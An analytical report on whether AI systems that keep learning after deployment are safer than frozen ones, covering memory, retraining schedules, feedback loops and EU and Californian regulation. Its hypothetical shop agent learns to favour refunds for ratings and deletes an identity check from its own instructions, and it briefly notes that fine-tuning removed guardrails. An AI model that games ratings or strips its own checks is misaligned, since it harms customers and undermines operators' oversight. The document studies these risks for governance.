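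Operators can also filter each note before the agent saves it, but filters don't catch everything. SafeEvolve still left 18.8 per cent of skills unsafe, down from 37.4 per cent.

The clearest advantage of memory is that an operator can delete one lesson and keep the rest. However, the deleted lesson's effects may remain. If a bad note influenced ten of an agent's case summaries, deleting the note leaves those summaries unchanged. A log of which notes the agent had read before writing each summary would help the operator find the affected summaries.

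Restoring an earlier version is straightforward for both if the operator has saved the old files or weights, but the restored version needs new tests. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some programs that had passed the old tests failed after the permission rules changed.

### What each definition requires

Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent that has a locked model but can keep notes, write tools and edit its own instructions. In March it saves a note that refunds earn good ratings. In April it writes a tool that exports customer records. In May it deletes one of two overlapping identity checks from its instructions. In June the shop switches to a cheaper model.

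The assessor's work depends on how the assessment defines the artifact:

| Assessed artifact | What to record | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | A checksum of the model, and who or what can replace it | After the June change |
| Weights, memory, tools and instructions | A dated copy of everything, each later change, and the notes and tools used for each task | After all four changes |
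| Weights, plus readable changes within set limits | The limits, the text of each change and where it came from | After the June change, and after any change that exceeds a limit or that reviewers cannot interpret |

Assessing only the weights takes the least effort, but the results support a claim only about the model without its memory and tools. The June retest could also fail to detect that the identity check is missing. The new model might need both checks, and the assessor would discover this only by testing it with the agent's current instructions.

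Assessing the whole system comes closest to assessing what customers use. The assessor first needs a complete list of the system's parts. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives the example of Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which sets out an agent's steps, tools and software environment in versioned files. The assessor also needs a record of which notes the agent retrieved, because a copy of the whole memory does not show which note caused a failure. Testing each time the agent writes a note would be impractical for a busy agent, so most tests would have to run at intervals, and a sudden change could go unnoticed between them.

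Assessing the limits on the agent's notes requires fewer full retests, but the assessor has to show that the agent stays safe with the worst notes those limits allow. A cap on length would not be enough, since the March note could be one sentence long. Reviewers might also approve that note, because it may be a true statement about ratings.

The shop could combine the last two approaches. It could lock the identity checks, require approval for new tools and test a copy of the whole agent every week. It would also test the agent after any change to its model, tools or instructions. The March note could still cause bad refunds for up to a week, so the shop would need a separate limit on how much the agent can refund.

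## Is a frozen model safer than one that keeps learning?

The online shop could have prevented the bad refunds by freezing its agent completely, with no notes and no new tools. But a frozen agent would keep quoting the old returns policy after the shop changed it. Freezing prevents the harm that comes from learning the wrong thing, while the harm from outdated knowledge grows as the world changes. Whether freezing is safer depends on which harm is larger and how much of each an operator can catch in time.

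### The case for continued learning

Medical regulators faced this choice in 2019, when the FDA published its first proposal for adaptive algorithms. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) replied that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks. They were more concerned about changes in the inputs, changes in the relation between inputs and right answers, and instability in the models themselves. The first two can affect a model whose weights never change. Babic and colleagues wanted continuous monitoring and did not conclude that devices should learn freely. According to Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warned that subtle updates and new types of data can both cause serious mistakes.

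Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, make a stronger case for learning. Their argument covers systems that still receive a reward signal after release and whose surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They identify four sources of change after deployment:

- **The system's own actions.** A recommendation system can change what its users like.
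- **Outside changes.** Seasons pass, hardware ages and markets shift.
- **New goals.** An operator may add a safety constraint or change its priorities.
- **New situations.** Some events never occurred in training, including rare disasters that the system wrongly treats as impossible.

Behdin and colleagues argue that in most real settings the best system never stops learning, although a program that has provably solved checkers has no reason to continue. Their main examples are Cursor's code-completion model and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor's users accepted more of the model's suggestions after online training. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using reinforcement learning to make matches and update the matching rule from live results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

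Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed system is safer because developers can test it exhaustively. They argue that a fixed system either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. They recommend continual validation and a fallback policy in case the learning system misbehaves.

This reply shows that freezing a model has drawbacks, but not that letting it keep learning has fewer. "Best" in their argument means best on a chosen measure of performance. If the measure is completed rides, a system can score highest and still make an occasional dangerous match. If the measure gives enough weight to rare harm, the best system might be one that stops learning. The argument also requires a reliable reward, and Behdin and colleagues accept that a failing sensor could corrupt what the system learns.

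### How quickly frozen models decay

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of decay and covers four industries. It used 32 data sets: two on the weather in Basel, four on delays in hospital outpatient departments, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. Each contained several years of records with no abrupt change in the quantity to be predicted. The study applied four common types of model to each data set, giving 128 combinations.

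For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. They picked a random release date *t*, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from T days later. They then calculated

E(T) = MSE(*t* + T) / MSE(*t*),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since release, which corresponds to a typical error about 41 per cent larger.

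Performance declined over time in 91 per cent of the combinations. This figure doesn't measure how far performance fell, and the patterns varied widely. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one of the weather data sets, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simpler linear model remained accurate. In other cases the median error stayed low but the worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the problem. Vela and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters as much as changes in the data. A developer who wants to freeze a model could therefore run this kind of test before release and choose a version whose performance declines slowly.

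A frozen model can also lose accuracy suddenly. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello et al., 2026) studied a process that separates methane from carbon dioxide. When the share of carbon dioxide in the incoming gas rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the original model still predicted a methane purity of 92.3 per cent, but the actual purity was 77.0 per cent. An operator who relied on the model alone would not have noticed the error.

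Long-run evidence from medicine is more mixed. The apparent decline in the US veterans' risk model's performance may largely reflect a fall in deaths and hospital admissions, and the Canadian chest X-ray classifier's average performance held up through the first wave of COVID-19. These results don't support a general rule that a clinical model becomes unsafe after a fixed number of years.

### What updates add

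Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, compared frozen and retrained models directly. They replayed 13 streams of data, eight of them real and five with artificial changes. One policy never retrained the model, one retrained it on a schedule, and one retrained it whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. The score was the number of correct predictions minus the cost of retraining. Here each retraining costs as much as one wrong prediction:

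| Data stream | Never retrain | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 |
| Airlines | 289,503 | 324,869 | 330,968 |
| Electricity | 32,430 | 33,157 | 32,538 |
| Weather | 12,454 | 12,585 | 12,446 |
| Poker hands | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 |
| Airlines, with corrupted inputs | 291,319 | 313,040 | 314,664 |

Scheduled retraining beat the frozen model on 12 of the 13 streams. It raised the score by 65 per cent for forest cover but by only 2 per cent for electricity. The poker data hardly changed, so 379 rounds of retraining did not improve the score.

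The result also depends on how heavily each update is weighted against prediction errors. When each retraining counted as much as 200 wrong predictions, scheduled retraining ranked below the frozen model on average. That weighting is plausible in a regulated industry, where an update may need its own safety assessment. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* gives another reason to limit retraining, citing earlier work in which less frequent retraining preserved forecast accuracy.

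Updating only part of a model may provide much of the benefit of continued learning. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used data from Samsung's chip production, where models estimate the quality of each silicon wafer from sensor readings. They froze the main model and let two small adapters learn after every wafer. On later, unseen data from two data sets, this method did 6.1 and 10.1 per cent better than its strongest competitor, from a group that included both frozen models and other online learners. But the test supplied the true measurement after every prediction, whereas factories usually measure only a sample of wafers.

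*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a similar design in a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail. A monitor that kept refitting its final stage ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites. On recorded runs of real robots, the refitted monitor did better for every robot-control model tested. In exploratory comparisons, it also beat a monitor that engineers reset and retrained from scratch, which suggests that a complete update isn't always best.

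Continual learning also reduced cost-related indicators in Feuerriegel's Bosch study, but some of the methods it was compared with learn from new products too. The result is therefore better evidence about how to update a factory model than about whether to freeze one.

Checks on what a system learns can matter more than the decision to let it learn. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about company data and stores definitions and reporting conventions as it learns. Without learning, it answered 13.7 per cent of 146 new questions correctly. With learning and a judge that decided which lessons to admit, it answered 36.3 per cent correctly. With learning but no judge, it answered 19.9 per cent correctly, losing about three-quarters of the improvement.

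Some systems barely improve after deployment. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) followed an agent that converts database code and remembers its past work. After seven updates, its score for matching reference solutions had risen by only 0.012 on average, from 0.141. For an agent like this, an assessor could reasonably ask why the operator should accept any risk from learning.

### When a model changes its own training data

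Retraining relies on recent data reflecting how the world works, but the data may not do so after people have acted on the model's predictions. Adam and colleagues (2020) and Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem for hospitals, where a model changes how doctors treat patients and developers then retrain it on the resulting records.

A small example shows how the loop can cause harm. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 similar patients a year, and 200 of them have a warning sign in their blood tests. Without extra treatment, 100 of these 200 die, as do 40 of the other 800. A model trained on these records gives patients with the sign a 50 per cent risk of death and the others a 5 per cent risk. Doctors give extra treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is above 25 per cent, and this prevents nine in ten deaths. Each year, developers retrain the model on the previous year's records:

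| Year | Training data | Predicted risk with the sign | Extra treatment | Deaths among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | None | No | 100 |
| 2 | Year 1 | 50% | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | Year 2 | 5% | No | 100 |
| 4 | Year 3 | 50% | Yes | 10 |

In year 2, only 10 of the 200 patients with the sign die, the same 5 per cent rate as in the other group. The retrained model therefore predicts no extra risk for patients with the sign, and doctors stop the treatment that had kept their death rate down. From year 2 to year 4, 120 patients with the sign die, compared with the 30 who would have died if the hospital had frozen the first model.

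An ordinary release test would not catch the error, because the retrained model's predictions match the year 2 records perfectly. Retraining on all past records instead of the latest year's only delays the problem. Years 1 and 2 together show 110 deaths among 400 patients with the sign, or 27.5 per cent, so treatment continues in year 3. By the end of year 3 the total is 120 deaths among 600 patients, or 20 per cent, so treatment stops in year 4.

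Drift monitoring can make this problem worse. In year 2, the first model predicts 100 deaths in the group, but only 10 occur. A detector that compares predictions with outcomes would raise an alarm, and an operator who responded by retraining would start the loop. A study of model decay could likewise mistake a successful model for one that had deteriorated.

Developers could record the extra treatment and train the model to predict what would happen without it. But if every patient with the sign receives the treatment, the new records contain no untreated cases. The hospital would have to rely on older data, on cases where doctors ignored the model, or on a trial that withholds the treatment from some patients. Such a trial would be hard to justify when the treatment prevents so many deaths.

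Lyft's system also changes its own data, since every match moves a driver to a new place. Learning works better there than in the hospital model because Lyft's system learns the value of its own decisions from their results. The hospital model predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and its users then intervene. A learning system is therefore more vulnerable to this feedback loop when its predictions trigger actions that are missing from its training records.

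Updating can also harm a system without such a loop. When Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software, an update rule that assumed a stable population left the software with lower sensitivity than if it had never been updated. The withdrawn GPT-4o update made a widely used assistant worse in a single release.

### Average accuracy and rare harm

The studies differ in which versions they compare and in what they count as success:

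| Study | Versions compared | Setting | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela and colleagues | Frozen models of different ages | Historical data | Prediction error |
| Sadeghian and colleagues | Frozen, scheduled and alarm-triggered | Replayed data | Correct predictions minus costs |
| Choi and colleagues | Frozen, online and partly frozen | Later factory data | Prediction error |
| *Streaming Failure Forecasting* | Frozen, continuously updated and reset | Simulations and recorded robot runs | Ranking of failures |
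| Lyft, as Behdin and colleagues report it | Matching policies, alternated over time | Live use | Rides, revenue and pickup times |

Most of these measures weight all errors equally, so a model that misjudges 1,000 flight delays by a few minutes looks worse than one that makes a single disastrous recommendation. Equal weighting can also make safeguards look less useful. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that tried each retrained model on part of the traffic before full release and could return to the old one. When retraining required few resources, removing this step raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial delayed useful updates and avoiding a severe failure earned no extra credit.

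Evidence from deployed systems is scarce and rarely isolates the effect of learning. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has controlled processes in car-parts factories since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs of models and retrains them about three times per product each quarter. Only 78 per cent of the retrained models pass tests on held-out production runs. A conventional controller runs in parallel and takes over if a model is unavailable or recommends settings outside the permitted range.

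Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the models, and process stability 10 to 25 per cent better than with the conventional controller. This is encouraging evidence for periodic updates with strict checks and a dependable fallback. However, the researchers all work for the company that makes the system, and the figures come from its internal records. The study also did not include a frozen version of the same models for comparison, so the factories might have been equally safe without retraining.

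Lyft's experiments came closer to a controlled comparison, because the company alternated between policies in live use. Such tests are good at measuring immediate effects on rides and waiting times but less suited to detecting slow harm, since harmful behavior the system learns in one period can carry over into the next.

### How often to update

The choice is rarely between freezing a model forever and changing it after every interaction. A simple calculation shows why an intermediate rate is often best. Let D be the number of additional errors a year that the model would be making by the end of a year without updates. Suppose that decay is steady and that every good update removes it completely. With *n* evenly spaced updates a year, decay then causes D/2*n* errors a year. If each update has a probability *q* of being bad, and a bad one causes *h* errors before the operator withdraws it,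 the total is

D/2*n* + *nqh*.

This is lowest when *n* = √(D/2*qh*).

Suppose D is 6,000, one update in 100 is bad, and a bad update causes 3,000 errors. The best rate is ten updates a year, which gives about 600 errors. One update a year gives about 3,030, mostly from decay, and daily updates give nearly 11,000, mostly from bad updates. If a bad update did 100 times as much damage, the best rate would fall to one update a year.

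Real updates are less regular than this calculation assumes. Smaller updates may carry less risk, so daily updates could be safer than it suggests, although small losses can accumulate. The calculation also counts all harm as ordinary errors, which makes little sense if the worst outcome is a death or help with a weapon. But it identifies the quantities an operator needs to estimate, and these differ greatly between uses.

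Continuous learning suits a system like Lyft's, where conditions change by the hour, results arrive quickly and a poor match does limited damage. It also suits a small adapter on a factory model, as long as someone keeps measuring the product. Periodic updates suit most medical and industrial models, because conditions change over months and staff have time to check each version. Freezing makes the most sense when the task is stable, feedback is slow or misleading, or one bad update could cause irreversible harm.

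A general-purpose assistant does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Its knowledge of software and current events goes out of date quickly, which favours learning, but its refusals protect against rare and severe harm, which favours freezing. A frozen assistant also remains vulnerable to any jailbreak attackers discover until the developer releases a correction. A reasonable compromise is to update its factual information often from checked sources and change its weights only through tested releases.

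### A trial that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by comparing three versions of one system, all started from the same checkpoint. One would stay frozen, one would receive tested updates every few months, and one would learn continuously within set limits. They would randomly assign whole hospitals or companies to a version, because colleagues who share a learning system also share its mistakes. Each version would learn only from its own sites, so that a feedback loop in one group could not affect the others.

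The trial would need to last at least a year, to allow for seasonal changes and slow decay. Its main measures should include severe harm as well as average accuracy. People who do not know which version produced an output should judge the harm, and an independent committee should be able to stop any version early.

The main obstacle to such a trial is the number of cases it needs. Suppose one version causes severe harm in one case in 10,000 and another in two cases in 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 independent cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Assigning whole sites to one version or the other would raise the number, because cases from the same hospital resemble each other. A large hospital network or a company with millions of users could run such a trial, but a small manufacturer would have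 to pool its data with others.

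## Can rules written for a finished model govern one that keeps changing?

Legislators had no results from such a trial when they had to decide how to treat learning systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, has specific rules for systems that keep learning after release. These rules suit a product with one stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but are much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant.

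### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Before release, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

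Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them at that time. A general statement that the system will improve with experience would therefore probably not be enough.

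The rule resembles a change control plan for a medical device, but it often involves less outside scrutiny. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. This means the company that wants its product to learn also judges whether the limits on learning are adequate, although authorities can investigate later.

Article 15(4) requires providers to develop learning systems so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one cause of shifts in a model's data. The Article's wording may be too narrow to cover some loops. In the hospital example, the loop began with accurate predictions that led doctors to save patients,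 so there was no obvious bias at the start. The provider would still have to meet the Article's general requirement of consistent performance throughout the system's life.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For most systems already on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. A hiring tool released in 2026 could therefore keep learning for years before anyone established whether its design had changed significantly.

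Practical guidance is still scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest in development. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE described these in June as forthcoming. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after release, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

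### A hiring tool retrained every month

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs and retrains it monthly on the latest 12 months of applications. The technical documentation describes the data and schedule and sets two limits. The tool must agree with expert recruiters on at least 85 per cent of test applications, and every demographic group's shortlisting rate must be at least 90 per cent of the highest group's rate.

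In May, the retrained tool scores 87 per cent on accuracy and 93 on fairness, so the vendor can release it without a new assessment. In June, it scores 88 and 86. The June version is more accurate, but releasing it would probably be a substantial modification because the change in fairness is outside the plan. The vendor can discard it and keep the May version.

Recital 128 describes learning as automatic adaptation, so monthly retraining by staff may not qualify. The result should be the same either way, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

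The limits date from the first assessment, so the vendor cannot relax them a little with each update. But it can choose loose limits at the start, and CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial one. That check would be valuable where a provider's limits apply to each update separately, though CERRE warns that it would add to the compliance burden. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that includes this study.

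An update can also stay within its plan and still cause problems in another system. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a risk score from one vendor to set the alarm thresholds in another vendor's patient monitor. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a declared plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The monitor, which nobody has changed, now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested and may miss patients who are deteriorating.

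### A tool that learns from each recruiter

Now suppose the hiring tool adapts separately to each recruiter's decisions. One recruiter sees the top 20 of 100 applicants and rejects two who have career gaps, though the gaps are not why she rejects them. The tool then ranks all applicants with career gaps lower. The next month, no applicant with a gap reaches the top 20, so the recruiter has no chance to approve one and the tool receives no evidence that it was wrong. If most applicants with career gaps are mothers, the tool now disadvantages women.

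Article 15(4) is meant for loops like this. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also uses a hiring assistant to illustrate it. The vendor could reserve a few places on each shortlist for randomly chosen qualified applicants, so the tool keeps receiving evidence about people it would have ranked lower.

The exception in Article 43(4) is harder to use here, because the vendor must determine the changes in advance, but what the tool learns depends on each recruiter's decisions. Bounded adaptation could solve this. For example, the vendor could let each recruiter's decisions change the importance of five listed skills by up to 20 per cent. Before release, it could test all 32 combinations of the highest and lowest settings, plus a sample of those in between. The vendor could not do this for a neural network that updates all its weights after every decision, because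 there would be no such list of settings to test.

Checking each version by its results on real applicants would take too long. If a recruiter's copy shortlists 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, a standard statistical test needs about 900 applicants of each sex for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The vendor can avoid this delay by running the same large set of test applications through every copy.

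It is also unclear who would be responsible for a recruiter's version. Under the Act, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But an employer whose staff use the tool as intended may not have "modified" it in any ordinary sense. The vendor designed the learning and can test it, so it makes more sense for the vendor to remain responsible unless the employer ignores the vendor's instructions.

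### When a general-purpose model changes

CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no first conformity assessment to compare later versions with. The Act instead places separate duties on the providers of the underlying models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not define what kind of modification creates a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines try to fill this gap by generally treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says few modifications are expected to meet this threshold. When one does, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

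Learning from ordinary use would almost never reach this threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that was trained with 10²⁵ calculations has learned from about 17 trillion tokens. A copy that learned from a million tokens of one user's work every day would need about 15,000 years to reach a third of that total. Yet training on ten harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed through learning in use.

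The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a better trigger for reassessment. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example by a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. For their own most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

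Gradual learning could trigger these duties, because under the code they depend on the effect of a change rather than the computing power used to make it. Switching on continual learning would be a deliberate change, so the developer would have to assess it first. The individual updates that follow are harder to classify. If they do not count as deliberate changes, the developer has to reassess the model only after noticing that something important has changed, and by then users may already have the changed version.

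California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, but the law leaves the choice of test to them. If a developer judges each update separately, gradual learning might never trigger a report, even though comparing the current model with the last one reported on would eventually reveal the change.

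### The case that learning weakens these rules

In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that learning driven by users would weaken common kinds of rule. Rules based on training compute would cover the wrong models, because a model could gain dangerous abilities after training. There could also be at least as many models as users. Audits before release would miss later changes. For example, a pharmaceutical company's copy of a model could gradually learn, from the company's everyday work, skills useful for making biological weapons.

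The third problem is liability. At present, developers know the most about a model and control its abilities and safeguards, so they are the obvious people to regulate. If users can change a model permanently, some of that control passes to people who understand the model much less.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates this with an insurance tool. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the resulting tool. Over time, without intending to, the agent changes the tool until it discriminates illegally against clients. The agent's use caused the harm, but the agent may have had no way to detect it. The developer has the expertise but did not make the change. The software company adapted a general model to an industry with its own risks.

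Wilf-Townsend leaves the question open. The software company seems the best place to start, because it chose to sell a tool that learns from insurance agents and could have tested each copy for discrimination. The developer should share responsibility if it supplied the learning method and failed to disclose a known weakness, and the agent should share it if they ignored a warning. The argument about lost control is also limited, because a company that runs the model still decides which user feedback counts, what can change and when learning stops. The company has much less control if people run the model on their own computers.

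European product liability law partly follows this reasoning. A new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because the fault developed after sale. The directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the insurance clients would have to rely on other laws.

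### Rules for the learning, the company or the system

Wilf-Townsend's article itself raises one reply to his argument, which is to regulate how developers allow their models to change. Article 43(4) already does this for high-risk systems. A similar rule for general-purpose models could require developers to declare which components may learn, from what feedback, and what change in behaviour would trigger new tests. Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also wants safety reports to state how long their findings remain valid, and notes that auditors would need continuing access to the training data, updates and current weights. This approach keeps responsibility with the people who understand the learning, but it depends on limits that nobody yet knows how to set well for a general-purpose model.

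Regulators can also govern the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For an assistant that keeps learning, a named manager could be responsible for the risk that its refusals weaken, and a separate team could check whether they have. Wilf-Townsend objects that company rules focused on development would miss what happens after release. That is a good reason to extend the duties beyond release, as the EU code does, rather than abandon them.

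In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, Goemans and colleagues see company rules as a foundation that other measures should supplement. They warn that such rules can become a box-ticking exercise, favour established firms and do little about models that anyone can download. They would also place duties on companies whose products make a model much more capable, though these companies may be hard to identify among the many that build on it. For AI agents, they suggest unique identifiers and limits on access, which are a kind of effect limit. They want these measures to complement rules for models, since the underlying model still constrains what a system can do.

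### The privacy cost of monitoring every version

Continuous monitoring would answer the objection that audits go out of date, but it would mean inspecting what a personal assistant has learned, which may reveal its user's illnesses, debts or plans to leave a job. Even an accurate monitor would expose many innocent people. If 100 of a million personal copies became dangerous, a monitor that detected 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 dangerous copies and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99 per cent of the people whose copies were investigated would have done nothing wrong.

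Goemans and colleagues consider monitoring by cloud providers most promising when it combines several signals, such as a warning about content and an unusual rise in computing use. If two independent signals each had the error rates in this example, raising an alarm only when both appeared would reduce false alarms to about 100 and still catch 81 dangerous copies. But real signals are rarely independent, and learning in use may need too little extra computing power for the rise to stand out. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

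A less intrusive method is to send every copy the same test questions, with learning switched off, and report only the scores. Nobody would need to read a user's conversations unless that user's copy failed. Tests for discrimination may still require sensitive data about real people, such as their ethnicity. The Omnibus allows providers and users of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

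Standard tests also require access to the copy. If it runs on a user's own computer, a regulator could enforce testing only by inspecting a private machine. For models with dangerous capabilities, it may be more practical to control whether developers release them in a form that can learn outside their supervision.
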